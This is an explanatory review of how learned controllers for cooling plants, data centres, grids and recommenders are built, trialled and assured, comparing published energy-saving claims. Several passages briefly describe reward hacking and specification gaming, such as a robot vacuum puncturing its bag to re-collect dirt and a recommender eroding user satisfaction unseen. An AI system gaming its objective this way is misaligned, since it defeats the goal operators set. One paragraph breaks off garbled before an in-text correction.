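# Safety assurance of learned controllers in industrial energy optimisation and recommender systems

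## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to assure one?

A learned controller repeatedly chooses actions using a rule fitted to data, whereas an ordinary controller follows rules that an engineer wrote and tuned by hand. Operators of cooling plants use learned controllers to cut energy use, and internet companies use them to decide which videos, songs or articles a person sees next. A common way to fit the rule is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores over time. Assuring a learned controller means showing, with reasons that others can check, that it will behave acceptably in the conditions it is meant for.

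In a large building's cooling plant, chillers (big refrigeration machines) cool water, pumps send it round the building to pick up heat, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane put a learned controller in charge of two such plants. Every five minutes, the controller receives 50 readings, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. It has to return 12 numbers within a minute. Some are setpoints, which are target values for lower-level equipment to maintain, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52°F. Others determine how many pumps or cooling towers run. The plant then runs for five minutes while meters record its energy use, and the loop starts again.

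The 50 readings make up the state, the 12 numbers are the action, and the score for each step is the reward. The reward here is the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes, so maximising reward minimises consumption. Good rules are hard to write by hand because the settings interact. Colder water from the cooling towers takes more fan power but saves compressor power in the chillers, and the best balance changes with the weather and the load. The readings also do not describe the plant completely. Luo and colleagues use "state" and "observation" interchangeably and accept that the 50 numbers may leave out things that affect what happens next.

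A recommender fits the same scheme. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe it for services like YouTube in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. The state is the system's record of the user: stated interests, the time of day, past recommendations, which of them the user accepted or ignored, and how long the user engaged with them. The action is a slate, the set of items shown together. The reward is a recorded response such as watch time. The user chooses an item or none, the system adds the response to the history, and it then composes the next slate. Ie and colleagues add that most practical recommenders predict only the immediate response to a recommendation and ignore its effect on later behaviour. A recommender is therefore not automatically a learned controller in the full sense.

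The two loops differ in the number of possible actions and in what the controller acts on. A recommender that fills a slate of ten places from a catalogue of 1,000 items has about 10^30 ordered slates to choose from, far too many to try. The system it acts on also includes a person, whose interests and habits respond to the slates.

### Policy, value and the constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps the state to an action. Its value function V^π(s) gives the total reward to expect from state s onwards if the controller keeps following π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) gives the same total when the controller takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

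$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

R(s, a) is the expected reward for the current step, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. A controller with a good estimate of Q can improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q from experience and repeating this improvement.

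The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, energy saved 100 steps ahead (a little over eight hours) counts for about 37 per cent of the same saving now. Designers of recommenders choose γ to match the expected length of a session, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). Luo and colleagues dropped discounting because building managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand. The team's model predicted average power over the next 15 minutes. This was too short to cover the decision to switch a chiller off, since the plant must not start and stop chillers more than once in two hours, and the team wrote separate rules by hand for the number of chillers.

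Reward alone would be a poor brief for a cooling plant, because the cheapest plant is one that stands idle while the building heats up. Luo and colleagues therefore state the task as a constrained problem, here with slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

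The first part is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward up to the horizon T. The limits x and y are action constraints, which apply to the command itself, such as "set this chiller no higher than 42°F". Software can check them before sending the command. The limit u is an observation constraint. It applies to the function c, which summarises a future measurement, such as the highest supply-water temperature between now and the time T_c. No one can check this limit in advance, so the controller has to predict c, and weather or a sudden change in load can make the prediction wrong. The plants had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints, and Luo and colleagues claim certainty only for the action constraints.

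Recommenders can also have both action constraints and observation constraints. Ie and colleagues allow for items that the system may not show in a given state by removing them from the set of available actions, which is an action constraint. A limit on how many users report a slate as offensive would be an observation constraint.

Much research uses a looser formula. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes this formula, called a constrained Markov decision process, in which the controller maximises reward while keeping the expected cumulative cost below a threshold. The expected cost is an average over possible runs, so a policy can meet the threshold and still do badly on a rare run if the ordinary runs are good enough to compensate. This matters greatly to the manager of a server room, who needs the temperature to stay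 below a limit at all times, not just on average.

### Learning on the live system, learning from logs

In online learning, the controller explores by trying actions with unknown results on the system it is meant to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that an operator cannot deliberately overload a production network to teach a controller about routing. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) adds cost and time as reasons to avoid learning from scratch on a live system. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline learning as learning from previously collected data with no further collection. The policy that was running when the system recorded the data is called the logging policy, and the actions it took determine what a controller can learn from the data.

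A new policy may prefer actions that the logging policy never took, and there is then no data behind the estimate of Q for those actions. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem. They had less than a year of records from the baseline controller, Trane's hand-written rules, and those rules were deterministic, so many settings hardly varied. A neural network trained on the records predicted energy use well from weather and load, but its predictions did not depend on the actions, so it was useless for choosing between them despite its acceptable error score. The team eventually trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running the plant, although there were about ten times as many baseline records. The controller gathered around 300 samples a day, used 5 per cent of its decisions to try promising but uncertain actions, and was retrained daily. It therefore combined the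 two approaches, learning from logs while continuing to collect new data on a working plant.

Large recommenders have one initial advantage over a plant run by fixed rules. Ie and colleagues note that recommender policies commonly include some randomness, so their logs contain variation that the plant's logs lack.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that a policy trained offline, without interacting with the live system, is less prone to reward hacking (finding unintended behaviour that scores well) because it cannot explore. It also warns that drift in the environment becomes a larger concern. Cooling plants drift as scale and dirt build up in their heat exchangers over months or years. Cleaning the exchangers then raises the chiller's efficiency at once, so a policy trained on last season's data no longer reflects how the machine behaves.

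### Where the learned part sits

In a building, the learned part usually does supervisory control, which means it picks setpoints for local controllers to track and seldom moves a valve itself. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reviews these layers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and identifies four possible roles for reinforcement learning: tuning an existing local controller, replacing it, working together with a model-based controller, or supervising by issuing setpoints and schedules. The learned part's authority over the equipment differs in each role, and so does what its designers have to prove.

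Most of the local controllers are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. A PID controller compares a measurement with its setpoint and computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The accumulated term removes the steady offset that a purely proportional correction leaves. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that engineers usually leave the speed term off in buildings because temperatures there change slowly.

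Model-predictive control is the main alternative to reinforcement learning at the supervisory level. It uses an explicit model of the plant to compute the cheapest sequence of actions over a coming period within the limits, carries out the first action, measures again and repeats the calculation. Luo and colleagues say they chose reinforcement learning partly because model-predictive control needs a model built and maintained for every building. But they also describe long work with HVAC experts on sensor data, model tests and the wording of limits, so it is not obvious how much labour the choice saved.

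When a learned controller has a supervisory role, other control components stay in place around it. In the two plants, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. When no permitted action remained, control went back to the baseline rules. Production recommenders are roughly similar, in that a separate retrieval stage often narrows the catalogue before the learned policy ranks anything.

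### Assurance as an argument

Engineers in hazardous industries have long written safety cases. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page, following Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The British Standards Institution's *safety case* (2023), part of its vocabulary for automated vehicles, requires the system to be "acceptably safe", which reflects the fact that no system is free of risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance more broadly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A cooling controller that never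 overheats anything but saves no energy could pass the British definitions, but it would fail the American one because it doesn't achieve its intended outcome.

All of these definitions need an argument as well as data. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them give only the appearance of assurance. Imrie and colleagues illustrate this gap with a small example, a simulated delivery vehicle under a learned controller. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10 per cent of missions. In 1,000 trials it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.56 per cent of missions. The developers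 in the example pass it on as compliant.

Two of those three results do not establish the claim. Sampling error on 1,000 trials is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60 per cent even though the measured rate was 60.2. An average of 15.94 steps does not show how many missions went past 20. The verification team then ran 250 further trials with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. The average stay in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so some missions must have exceeded the 20-step limit. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails in that situation and that its developers should revise their plans.

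An assurance claim for a learned controller therefore has to state the conditions under which it holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what the claim should specify, including the model version, the operating domain and the acceptable level of risk, along with the changes that should require restriction or revalidation. For a cooling plant, these changes might include a new chiller, a recalibrated sensor or a summer hotter than any in the data.

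### Limit failure and target failure

A learned controller can fail in two ways that require different evidence. In a limit failure, the system leaves its permitted range, as when a server aisle overheats or a recommender shows a barred item. In a target failure, the system stays within every limit and improves its metric without advancing the goal the metric represents. For example, a recommender may increase watch time without making users more satisfied.

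Research on AI safety has drawn similar lines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda, treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)

(Correction: the paragraph just above broke off in a garbled sentence. The paragraph below replaces it.)

Research on AI safety makes similar distinctions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats wrong objective functions separately from unsafe exploration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, scores each program on a performance measure that may differ from its reward. It classes a failure as a specification problem if the two differ and as a robustness problem if they agree. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the mismatch with a robot vacuum that is rewarded for collecting dirt and, without any bug in its software, might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt for ever. These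 categories match limit and target failure only loosely, because a designer can also specify the wrong limit.

Discussion of plants focuses on limits because the harm is physical and can come within minutes, engineers can state most limits as numbers, and a meter measures something close to the goal, since the operator wants to use less energy. In a recommender, software can remove barred items before anyone sees them, but the goal can't be measured directly. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) models user satisfaction as a hidden quantity that changes slowly, and reports that a policy can influence such quantities over a span of up to 10,000 to 100,000 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 steps away has practically no weight, so a policy can gradually reduce satisfaction without visibly lowering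 its own score.

Both failures still occur in both settings. A recommender's filter can miss an item that is illegal to show to children. A plant controller's reward can count the energy used by the chillers but omit the energy used by fans elsewhere in the building.

In the cooling trials, the supply water was limited to a maximum of 45°F, as measured by a master sensor that read 2°F lower than the sensor inside the chiller. The learned controller raised the chiller's setpoint to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller found, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was reading high. But if the master sensor was reading low, the water was 2°F warmer than the limit allowed, and no alarm tied to that sensor would have sounded.

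## How do learned controllers run cooling plants and power systems?

The controller in the Trane trials was developed from one that Google built for its own data centres. Cooling takes around 30 to 40 per cent of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). On the water side, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water, as in the two Trane plants. On the air side, fans in the server room blow air across coils carrying that water and into the cold aisles, the corridors from which servers draw their air. Most of the controllers below control only the water side or the air side, so a 10 per cent saving can mean quite different amounts of electricity for different controllers.

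### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators checked and implemented by hand. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a post on DeepMind's website, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that the operators learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked for similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres, while operators supervised it and could take back control at any time.

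Every five minutes, the software feeds readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks, which predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system checks the commands again before carrying them out.

Gamble and Gao measured performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. Compared with the period before the software took control, efficiency was 12 per cent better when direct control began and around 30 per cent better nine months later. They attributed the improvement to additional training data and expected further gains, because they had initially confined the controller to a narrow range of settings.

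In a before-and-after comparison, the controller's measured effect includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Dividing electricity use by tons of cooling corrects for the amount of cooling but not for the weather, and a ton of cooling takes less electricity when it is cold outside. One operator in the post praises the software for exploiting winter conditions. The published curve is a trailing twelve-month figure, which would even out the seasons, but the controller had been running for less than a year, and Gamble and Gao do not explain what filled the rest of the window. They also do not explain their count of training examples, which rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. One reading every five minutes gives about 105,000 a year per site, so they must have counted something else or pooled a great many records.

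In the same month, the trade publication Electronics Cooling (2018) wrote that much of Google's data "remains unpublished". Four years later, Luo and colleagues still cited the 2018 post as their reference for the data-centre controller.

It is also unclear whether the controller counts as reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao do not use the term, and the method they describe could be ordinary prediction followed by a search for the setting with the best predicted result. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), by other Google researchers, describes DeepMind's earlier data-centre work simply as machine learning with a predictive model of efficiency. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core is similar to Google's.

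Such software arguably counts as reinforcement learning because it acts, records the outcome, retrains on it and acts again, which is the loop that defines the method. However, a controller that looks only a few minutes ahead does little sequential planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a check from Facebook's Horizon platform for whether a problem is sequential. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem reduces to a bandit, where estimating the immediate return of each action is enough. A cooling plant is probably a sequential problem, since stopping a chiller now changes the water temperature at the next decision. Whether Google's controller made any use of that is not public. The label matters little for safety, because operators need the same evidence for a learned controller in either case.

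### A linear model learned in three hours

Lazic and colleagues worked on air-side cooling in a large data centre with several dozen air-handling units. Each unit has two controls, its fan speed and the opening of its cold-water valve. Each unit's existing PID controller used readings only from nearby sensors. Some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity to compensate, and a supervisory layer of hand-written rules had to rebalance them.

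The replacement is model-predictive control with a model learned from data. The model is linear:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\, x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\, u_{t-k} + C\, d_{t-1}$$

Here x holds the temperatures and air pressures, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the factors the controller cannot influence, such as the servers' power draw and the temperature of the incoming water. The matrices A, B and C contain the numbers to learn. Each time step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the previous two and a half minutes. Each sensor's reading depends only on the few nearest units, and equivalent positions on the floor share the same numbers. This leaves so few numbers to learn that a few hours of data are enough.

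For three hours, the software moved every fan and valve in small random steps, within ranges that historical data suggested were safe. It then took control of the cooling, recalculating its commands every 30 seconds to keep predicted temperatures and pressures close to their setpoints while minimising fan power and water use. Lazic and colleagues compare these three hours with the weeks engineers typically spend setting up and testing the cooling of a new server floor.

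The data from deliberate exploration proved more useful than a much larger archive. The team fitted a second model to a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data, and let each model run the floor for about a day. Running costs were about 7 per cent higher with the second model. The PID controllers had held conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of the fans and valves. A third model, fitted to three hours of data from a controller that always took its best guess and never explored, had running costs 27 per cent higher than the first, although the incoming water was also somewhat warmer that day. Trane's baseline records later proved uninformative in the same way.

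Lazic and colleagues compared one day of the new controller with a week of PID control. They kept only the times and units where temperature and pressure were close to their setpoints, about 74 per cent of the data for each controller, and grouped them by server load and water temperature. Overall, the new controller scored 18 per cent lower on the cost function it minimises but was only 6 per cent cheaper in money. The figures differ because the cost function penalises the squares of fan speed and valve opening, which is convenient to optimise but only approximates the bill. A variant that regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly was about 9 per cent cheaper in money. The PID controllers were cheaper when the load was light and the incoming water cold.

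The trial lasted only a day, and Lazic and colleagues write that measuring the savings precisely would need longer experiments. But the paper does show where the old system did better and how much data the analysis left out. It also passed peer review at NIPS (2018), which published the reviewers' reports.

### How the Trane controller makes a decision

Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, adapts the Google approach to buildings where several chillers run together and cooling demand changes more often than in a data centre. Its networks predict the consequences of a very large number of possible actions, and a search picks one.

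Once a day, the team retrains ten neural networks on all the data the controller has collected. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. They tend to disagree more where data are sparse, so the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and 12 proposed settings and returns 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24, which correspond to the observation constraints, are each the highest or lowest value that a particular sensor will reach in that time. The training targets are what the meters and sensors recorded after each past action.

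Every five minutes, the software generates candidate combinations of settings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the 12 settings allow about 10 million combinations. The software builds them one setting at a time and drops a partial combination as soon as it breaks an action constraint, which typically leaves around 100,000. If more remain, it discards some at random. Most candidates are close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few are further away.

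Next, the software removes the candidates that look likely to break an observation constraint. Write μ_c for the average of the ten predictions for a constrained sensor, σ_c for their standard deviation and u for the limit. A candidate a survives if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F on average. The controller adds the standard deviation of their predictions to this average. If the standard deviation is 0.2°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the controller keeps the candidate action. If it is 0.5°F, the sum is 45.1°F and the controller rejects the action. Disagreement among the networks therefore leaves the controller fewer actions to choose from. The margin does not protect against errors that all ten networks share, which could occur under a sudden load unlike anything in the data. Luo and colleagues therefore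 say that the controller respects these limits if its prediction model is correct.

The last step is the choice among the survivors. In 95 per cent of decisions, the controller takes the candidate with the lowest penalised energy prediction:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \left[\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)\right]$$

In the other 5 per cent of decisions, the controller explores by drawing a candidate at random, with a higher probability for lower values of μ_E − σ_E. Ordinary decisions add σ_E instead of subtracting it. For example, one candidate might have a predicted 500 kW and a standard deviation of 10 kW, and another 495 kW and 30 kW. An ordinary decision picks the first, which has the lower score, 510 against 525. An exploring decision is more likely to pick the second, which scores 465 against 490, because it might turn out to be much better and trying it provides new data. Exploring actions have to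 pass the same filter as all the others.

Luo and colleagues' controller searches for the 12 settings, which takes more computation than having a policy network output them directly but lets software test each candidate against the written limits. They decided against a policy network, the more usual design, because some limits were complicated formulas involving several measurements, and they saw no easy way to make a network's output satisfy all of them together.

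The controller also relied on a good deal of human judgement. Engineers selected its 50 readings from 176, and a hand-written rule set the number of chillers. That number had a large effect on energy use. At a load of about 200 tons, two chillers used more energy than one, while at 800 tons they used less. The trials compared the whole package with Trane's rules, so the saving cannot be divided between the networks and the new chiller rule.

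### What the Trane trials measured

The first trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and the second in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's baseline controller alternated daily, so each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The analysts discarded the first two hours after every handover, since the plant was still responding to the previous controller's settings. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same band, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each band.

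BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the baseline at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Luo and colleagues argue that the saving over an average plant would probably be larger, because engineers had tuned the baseline while preparing the buildings for the trial. This is reasonable, but the trials did not test it.

Daily alternation is a strong design for a trial in a building because it controls for most of the weather and load differences that distort a before-and-after comparison. However, Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the savings, and the controller kept changing throughout the trial. Savings grew over time, possibly because of better networks, software fixes, or autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The trial could not separate these explanations, and it was too short to test the controller with individual components removed.

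BCOOLER saved most in cool weather at low load and least in hot weather at high load, since a controller has few choices when machines are running near full capacity. The trials ran in the months between warm and cool weather. Luo and colleagues take the variety of conditions as a sign that the results would hold all year, but a site with a long hot summer might still save less over a year than these three months suggest.

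Luo and colleagues report constraint violation rates for one of the two trials. BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the baseline's. Both controllers violated some constraints, partly because the team had set certain limits too tightly and later revised them. The trial therefore supports only the claim that the learned controller met the constraints about as often as the rules it replaced.

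### Learning from old records in a Chinese data centre

Zhan and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company Global Data Solutions, trained a controller entirely on records from the existing PID controllers, without exploration or a simulator, an approach both Google teams had found unpromising. The controller runs the air side of a server room, setting a fan speed and a valve opening for each of 10 or 11 cooling units every five minutes. The records came from two rooms, covering 20 months in one (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000).

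They too found the records narrow, and they compensate by building some knowledge of the room into the model. The first piece is the layout. A graph neural network, which passes information only along specified connections, links each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units close enough to affect it. The second is a condition called time-reversal symmetry. The model compresses the room's state and the action into short lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. One network, f, predicts how the state will change over the next step. Another, g, starts from the resulting state and predicts the change in the opposite direction. Training penalises any failure of the two to cancel:

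$$\ell = \left\lVert\, f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a\big) \right\rVert^2$$

If f predicts that a sensor will warm by one degree, g should predict a fall of one degree when the step is reversed. This consistency check discourages the networks from memorising chance patterns in a limited set of records. It contains less physics than its name suggests, since heat does not flow back from the air into the servers.

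The policy then maximises an estimate of long-term reward, Q, minus two penalties. In simplified notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2 - \ell\,\right]$$

The reward used to learn Q penalises energy use and high temperatures. The squared term keeps the policy close to the action a that the old controller took in the same state, and the last term discourages actions for which the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other. The number λ sets how far the policy may depart from the recorded actions. Unlike BCOOLER, this controller uses a policy network to output commands directly. The software averages each command with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes.

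Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit because production managers would not let them test weaker methods on live servers. Seven controllers each ran the room for six hours at low, medium and high load, under a cold-aisle limit of 22°C. The new controller was the most efficient of those that kept to the limit throughout. CCA, an earlier learned controller for data centres, saved energy but let the aisle overheat. The comparison is a little unfair to CCA, which was designed to train in a simulator but here had to learn from records.

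The production trials ran from January to December 2024 in a commercial data centre that hosts a large Chinese video-sharing site. The operator let the controller run four cooling units at first, then six, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues report that over more than 2,000 hours the controller broke no safety or operating limit and the cold aisles stayed below 25°C.

The savings of 14 to 21 per cent are reductions in the energy used by the server room's cooling units divided by the energy used by its servers. In the first room, this ratio fell from 4.32 to 3.40 per cent when the controller ran every unit, a 21 per cent improvement that saved about 5 kW in a room whose servers draw around 580 kW. The figure leaves out the chillers and cooling towers. The controller tends to slow the fans and open the water valves a little wider, which might shift some of the cooling work to the water side.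 The team checked for this and found that the pump speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed steady after the controller took over, but they do not report the chillers' energy consumption.

The comparisons also differ in quality. The 21 per cent figure comes from comparing a 24-hour run in November with seven and a half hours of PID control in May. Better evidence comes from five consecutive days in May, two under PID control and three with the learned controller running four units. In hours that the team selected for similar server load, the improvement was 14 to 18 per cent. In the second room, the learned controller also ran four units for two weeks in June, followed by two weeks of PID control in July. The ratio was lower under the learned controller at every level of server load, and the advantage grew with the load, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues saw on the water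 side. However, the team switched controllers only once, so anything else that changed around 1 July would affect the result.

It is unclear why old records were enough here when the Google teams found theirs nearly useless. Zhan and colleagues had more data, up to 20 months compared with a single week in Google's air-side study and less than a year at the Trane plants. Their policy also stays close to what the old controller did, so it rarely relies on estimates for actions that the data do not cover. In the test room, a version trained without the symmetry condition was clearly less efficient, which suggests that the built-in structure also helped.

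### Training in a simulator at Meta

Most of Meta's data centres draw in outside air, mix it with warm exhaust when it is too cold, and spray it with water when it is too hot or dry. The supplied air must be between 65 and 85°F, with a relative humidity between 13 and 80 per cent. Within those limits, airflow affects cost most, because the fans must push all the air and the sprays must treat it. On its engineering site, Meta describes a learned controller that sets the airflow and leaves temperature and humidity to existing control loops.

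Meta considered it too risky to let a controller learn on live servers, so it trained the policy in a physics-based simulator of the building. The simulator calculates temperatures, air pressures and energy use from the building's geometry, materials, equipment, weather and server load. Starting from a recorded situation, the software tries many airflow settings in the simulator, keeps the situation-action pairs that earn the best reward, and fits the policy to them. A simulator can also include weather and loads that have never occurred at the site. Meta expects this to make the controller more reliable in unusual conditions and quicker to introduce in a new building that has no records yet. Both advantages depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the building.

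A pilot began in one region in 2021, with the policy directly controlling the airflow setpoint. Meta reports that over a couple of years the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and that temperatures never left the specified range. Meta does not explain what it compared these figures with. One of its charts plots the new airflow setpoint over a week beside the setpoint that the old control logic would have chosen, and Meta adds that airflow savings are easy to convert into fan energy savings. This suggests that it calculated the energy savings from airflow, perhaps without metering the two controllers separately. The airflow reduction may be modest, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so about 7 per cent less air would save 20 per cent of the energy. By the time it published these results, Meta was extending the method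 to its other existing data centres.

### Power plants, grids and telecom sites

Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier work on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling and found that most studies did not go beyond simulation. The few exceptions included controllers running live in a single office room, on one floor of an office building, and on the heat pumps and hot-water tanks of 20 houses.

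*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar situation for electricity. Researchers test learned controllers on real equipment in low-risk settings, mainly building energy management, but work on the grid itself takes place overwhelmingly in simulators, some derived from physical models and others fitted to data. Typical tasks are keeping voltages near their nominal value, dividing generation among power stations, and scheduling batteries and electric car charging.

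Most of the difficulty comes from the observation constraints, which limit voltages and line flows. Software can easily keep a generator's output within its rating, but the resulting voltages and line flows depend on everything else connected to the network, and the relationship is strongly nonlinear. Most of these limits also apply at every instant. A server room usually takes minutes to overheat, which leaves time for a fallback to take over, while problems on a grid can spread within seconds. Su and colleagues warn that even methods that guarantee compliance in theory may violate the limits in practice, because simulators differ from real networks and nobody can forecast wind, sun and demand exactly.

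Operators have gone further inside individual plants. Su and colleagues list a gas-turbine project by Siemens and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, and DeepThermal, which optimises combustion in coal-fired boilers and has run at four Chinese power stations. DeepThermal is an earlier offline-learning system from the lead researcher of the Tsinghua cooling project. The list also includes work at the Canadian telecom operator TELUS and the cooling of telecom sites. A power station has a control room, trained staff and existing protective systems around the learned controller, much as the Trane plants had a building management system. Inclusion in the list shows that an operator accepted the controller, but measuring its savings would require a comparison like those in the cooling trials.

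Simulated savings often look as good as measured ones. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) reports that a learned controller beat the built-in one by 22 per cent in a simulated data centre, but its use in an actual IBM data centre was still only planned. The gap between simulated and measured results has persisted. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a recent review, criticises researchers who build accurate forecasts of data-centre behaviour for seldom working out how much energy the forecasts save.

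### Ranking the savings claims

The table puts the claims in order by how well each comparison isolates the effect of the controller, whatever the size of the saving.

| Controller | Comparison | What the percentage refers to | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER (Luo and colleagues) | Alternate days for three months at each of two sites, matched for weather and load | Energy of the whole chiller plant | 9% and 13% |
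| Tsinghua (Zhan and colleagues) | Consecutive days and adjoining fortnights; the highest figures use a baseline from another season | Energy of the server-room cooling units relative to the servers | 14–21% |
| Google air side (Lazic and colleagues) | One day against one week, matched for load and water temperature | Cost of fan power and water on the server floor | 6–9% |
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Before and after, over nine months at multiple sites | Electricity per ton of cooling | 12%, rising to about 30% |
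| Meta | Not described | Supply-fan energy; water | 20%; 4% |
| IBM testbed (*Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*) | Simulation only | Simulated power use | 22% |

BCOOLER ranks first because its controllers alternated dozens of times, so a warm week or a busy month affected both. The controllers in the Tsinghua trials switched only a few times, but the runs were long and the operator handed over control in stages, which gave several separate comparisons. The trial of the linear model lasted only one day, but it ranks above Google's nine months of direct control because Lazic and colleagues matched the conditions and published the results for each group, including the one in which their controller did worse.

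Google's 2018 figure is the largest saving in the table, but it comes from one of the weakest designs. The only trial with repeated switching found about a third to under half as much. Part of that difference may be real, since a data centre and a shopping complex offer different room for improvement. Google's figure could also be entirely accurate. It covers more sites than any other claim in the table and a longer period than most, and the company could settle much of the doubt by publishing the baseline and the weather records. In all five live cases, people from the organisations that built the controller measured the savings.

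## How does reinforcement learning choose what a recommender shows?

A cooling plant runs under one controller at a time, so its operators have to compare controllers on different days. A video service can randomly assign users to two policies and run both over the same days. This design, called an A/B test, exposes both groups to the same season and news. Most of the live results below come from A/B tests. The companies ran the tests and reported the results themselves, as the builders of the cooling controllers did.

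### From a catalogue to a slate

In 2019, Ie and colleagues described YouTube as having on the order of a billion users and 100 million videos. A recommender often has only tens of milliseconds to respond, which is too little time for a large neural network to score every video, so the recommender narrows the choice in stages.

The first stage is retrieval, also called candidate generation, which cuts the catalogue to a few hundred items with fast, rough methods. A common method is the two-tower model, in which one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each item. Software then looks up the items whose numbers best match the user's. The next stage is scoring, in which a larger network separately predicts clicks, likes, watch time and other responses for each candidate. Ranking then combines these predictions into one number per item and sorts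 the items. Many services add a re-ranking step that adjusts the list as a whole, for example to separate near-identical videos.

Reinforcement learning can be used at any of these stages, and the stage determines how much control the learned policy has. A learned retriever only selects candidate items, and a separate ranker determines whether anyone sees them. If the ranker is learned, it sets the order, but only among the items that retrieval supplied.

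### Credit for later behaviour

Most recommenders use supervised learning. A network learns from logged examples to predict the user's next response, and the system shows the items with the best predicted responses. Suppose a user would watch video A for ten minutes and then usually leave, but would watch video B for six minutes and then other videos for eight more. A system that predicts only the next response would show A. A system that also counts later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, values B at 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 minutes and would show B.

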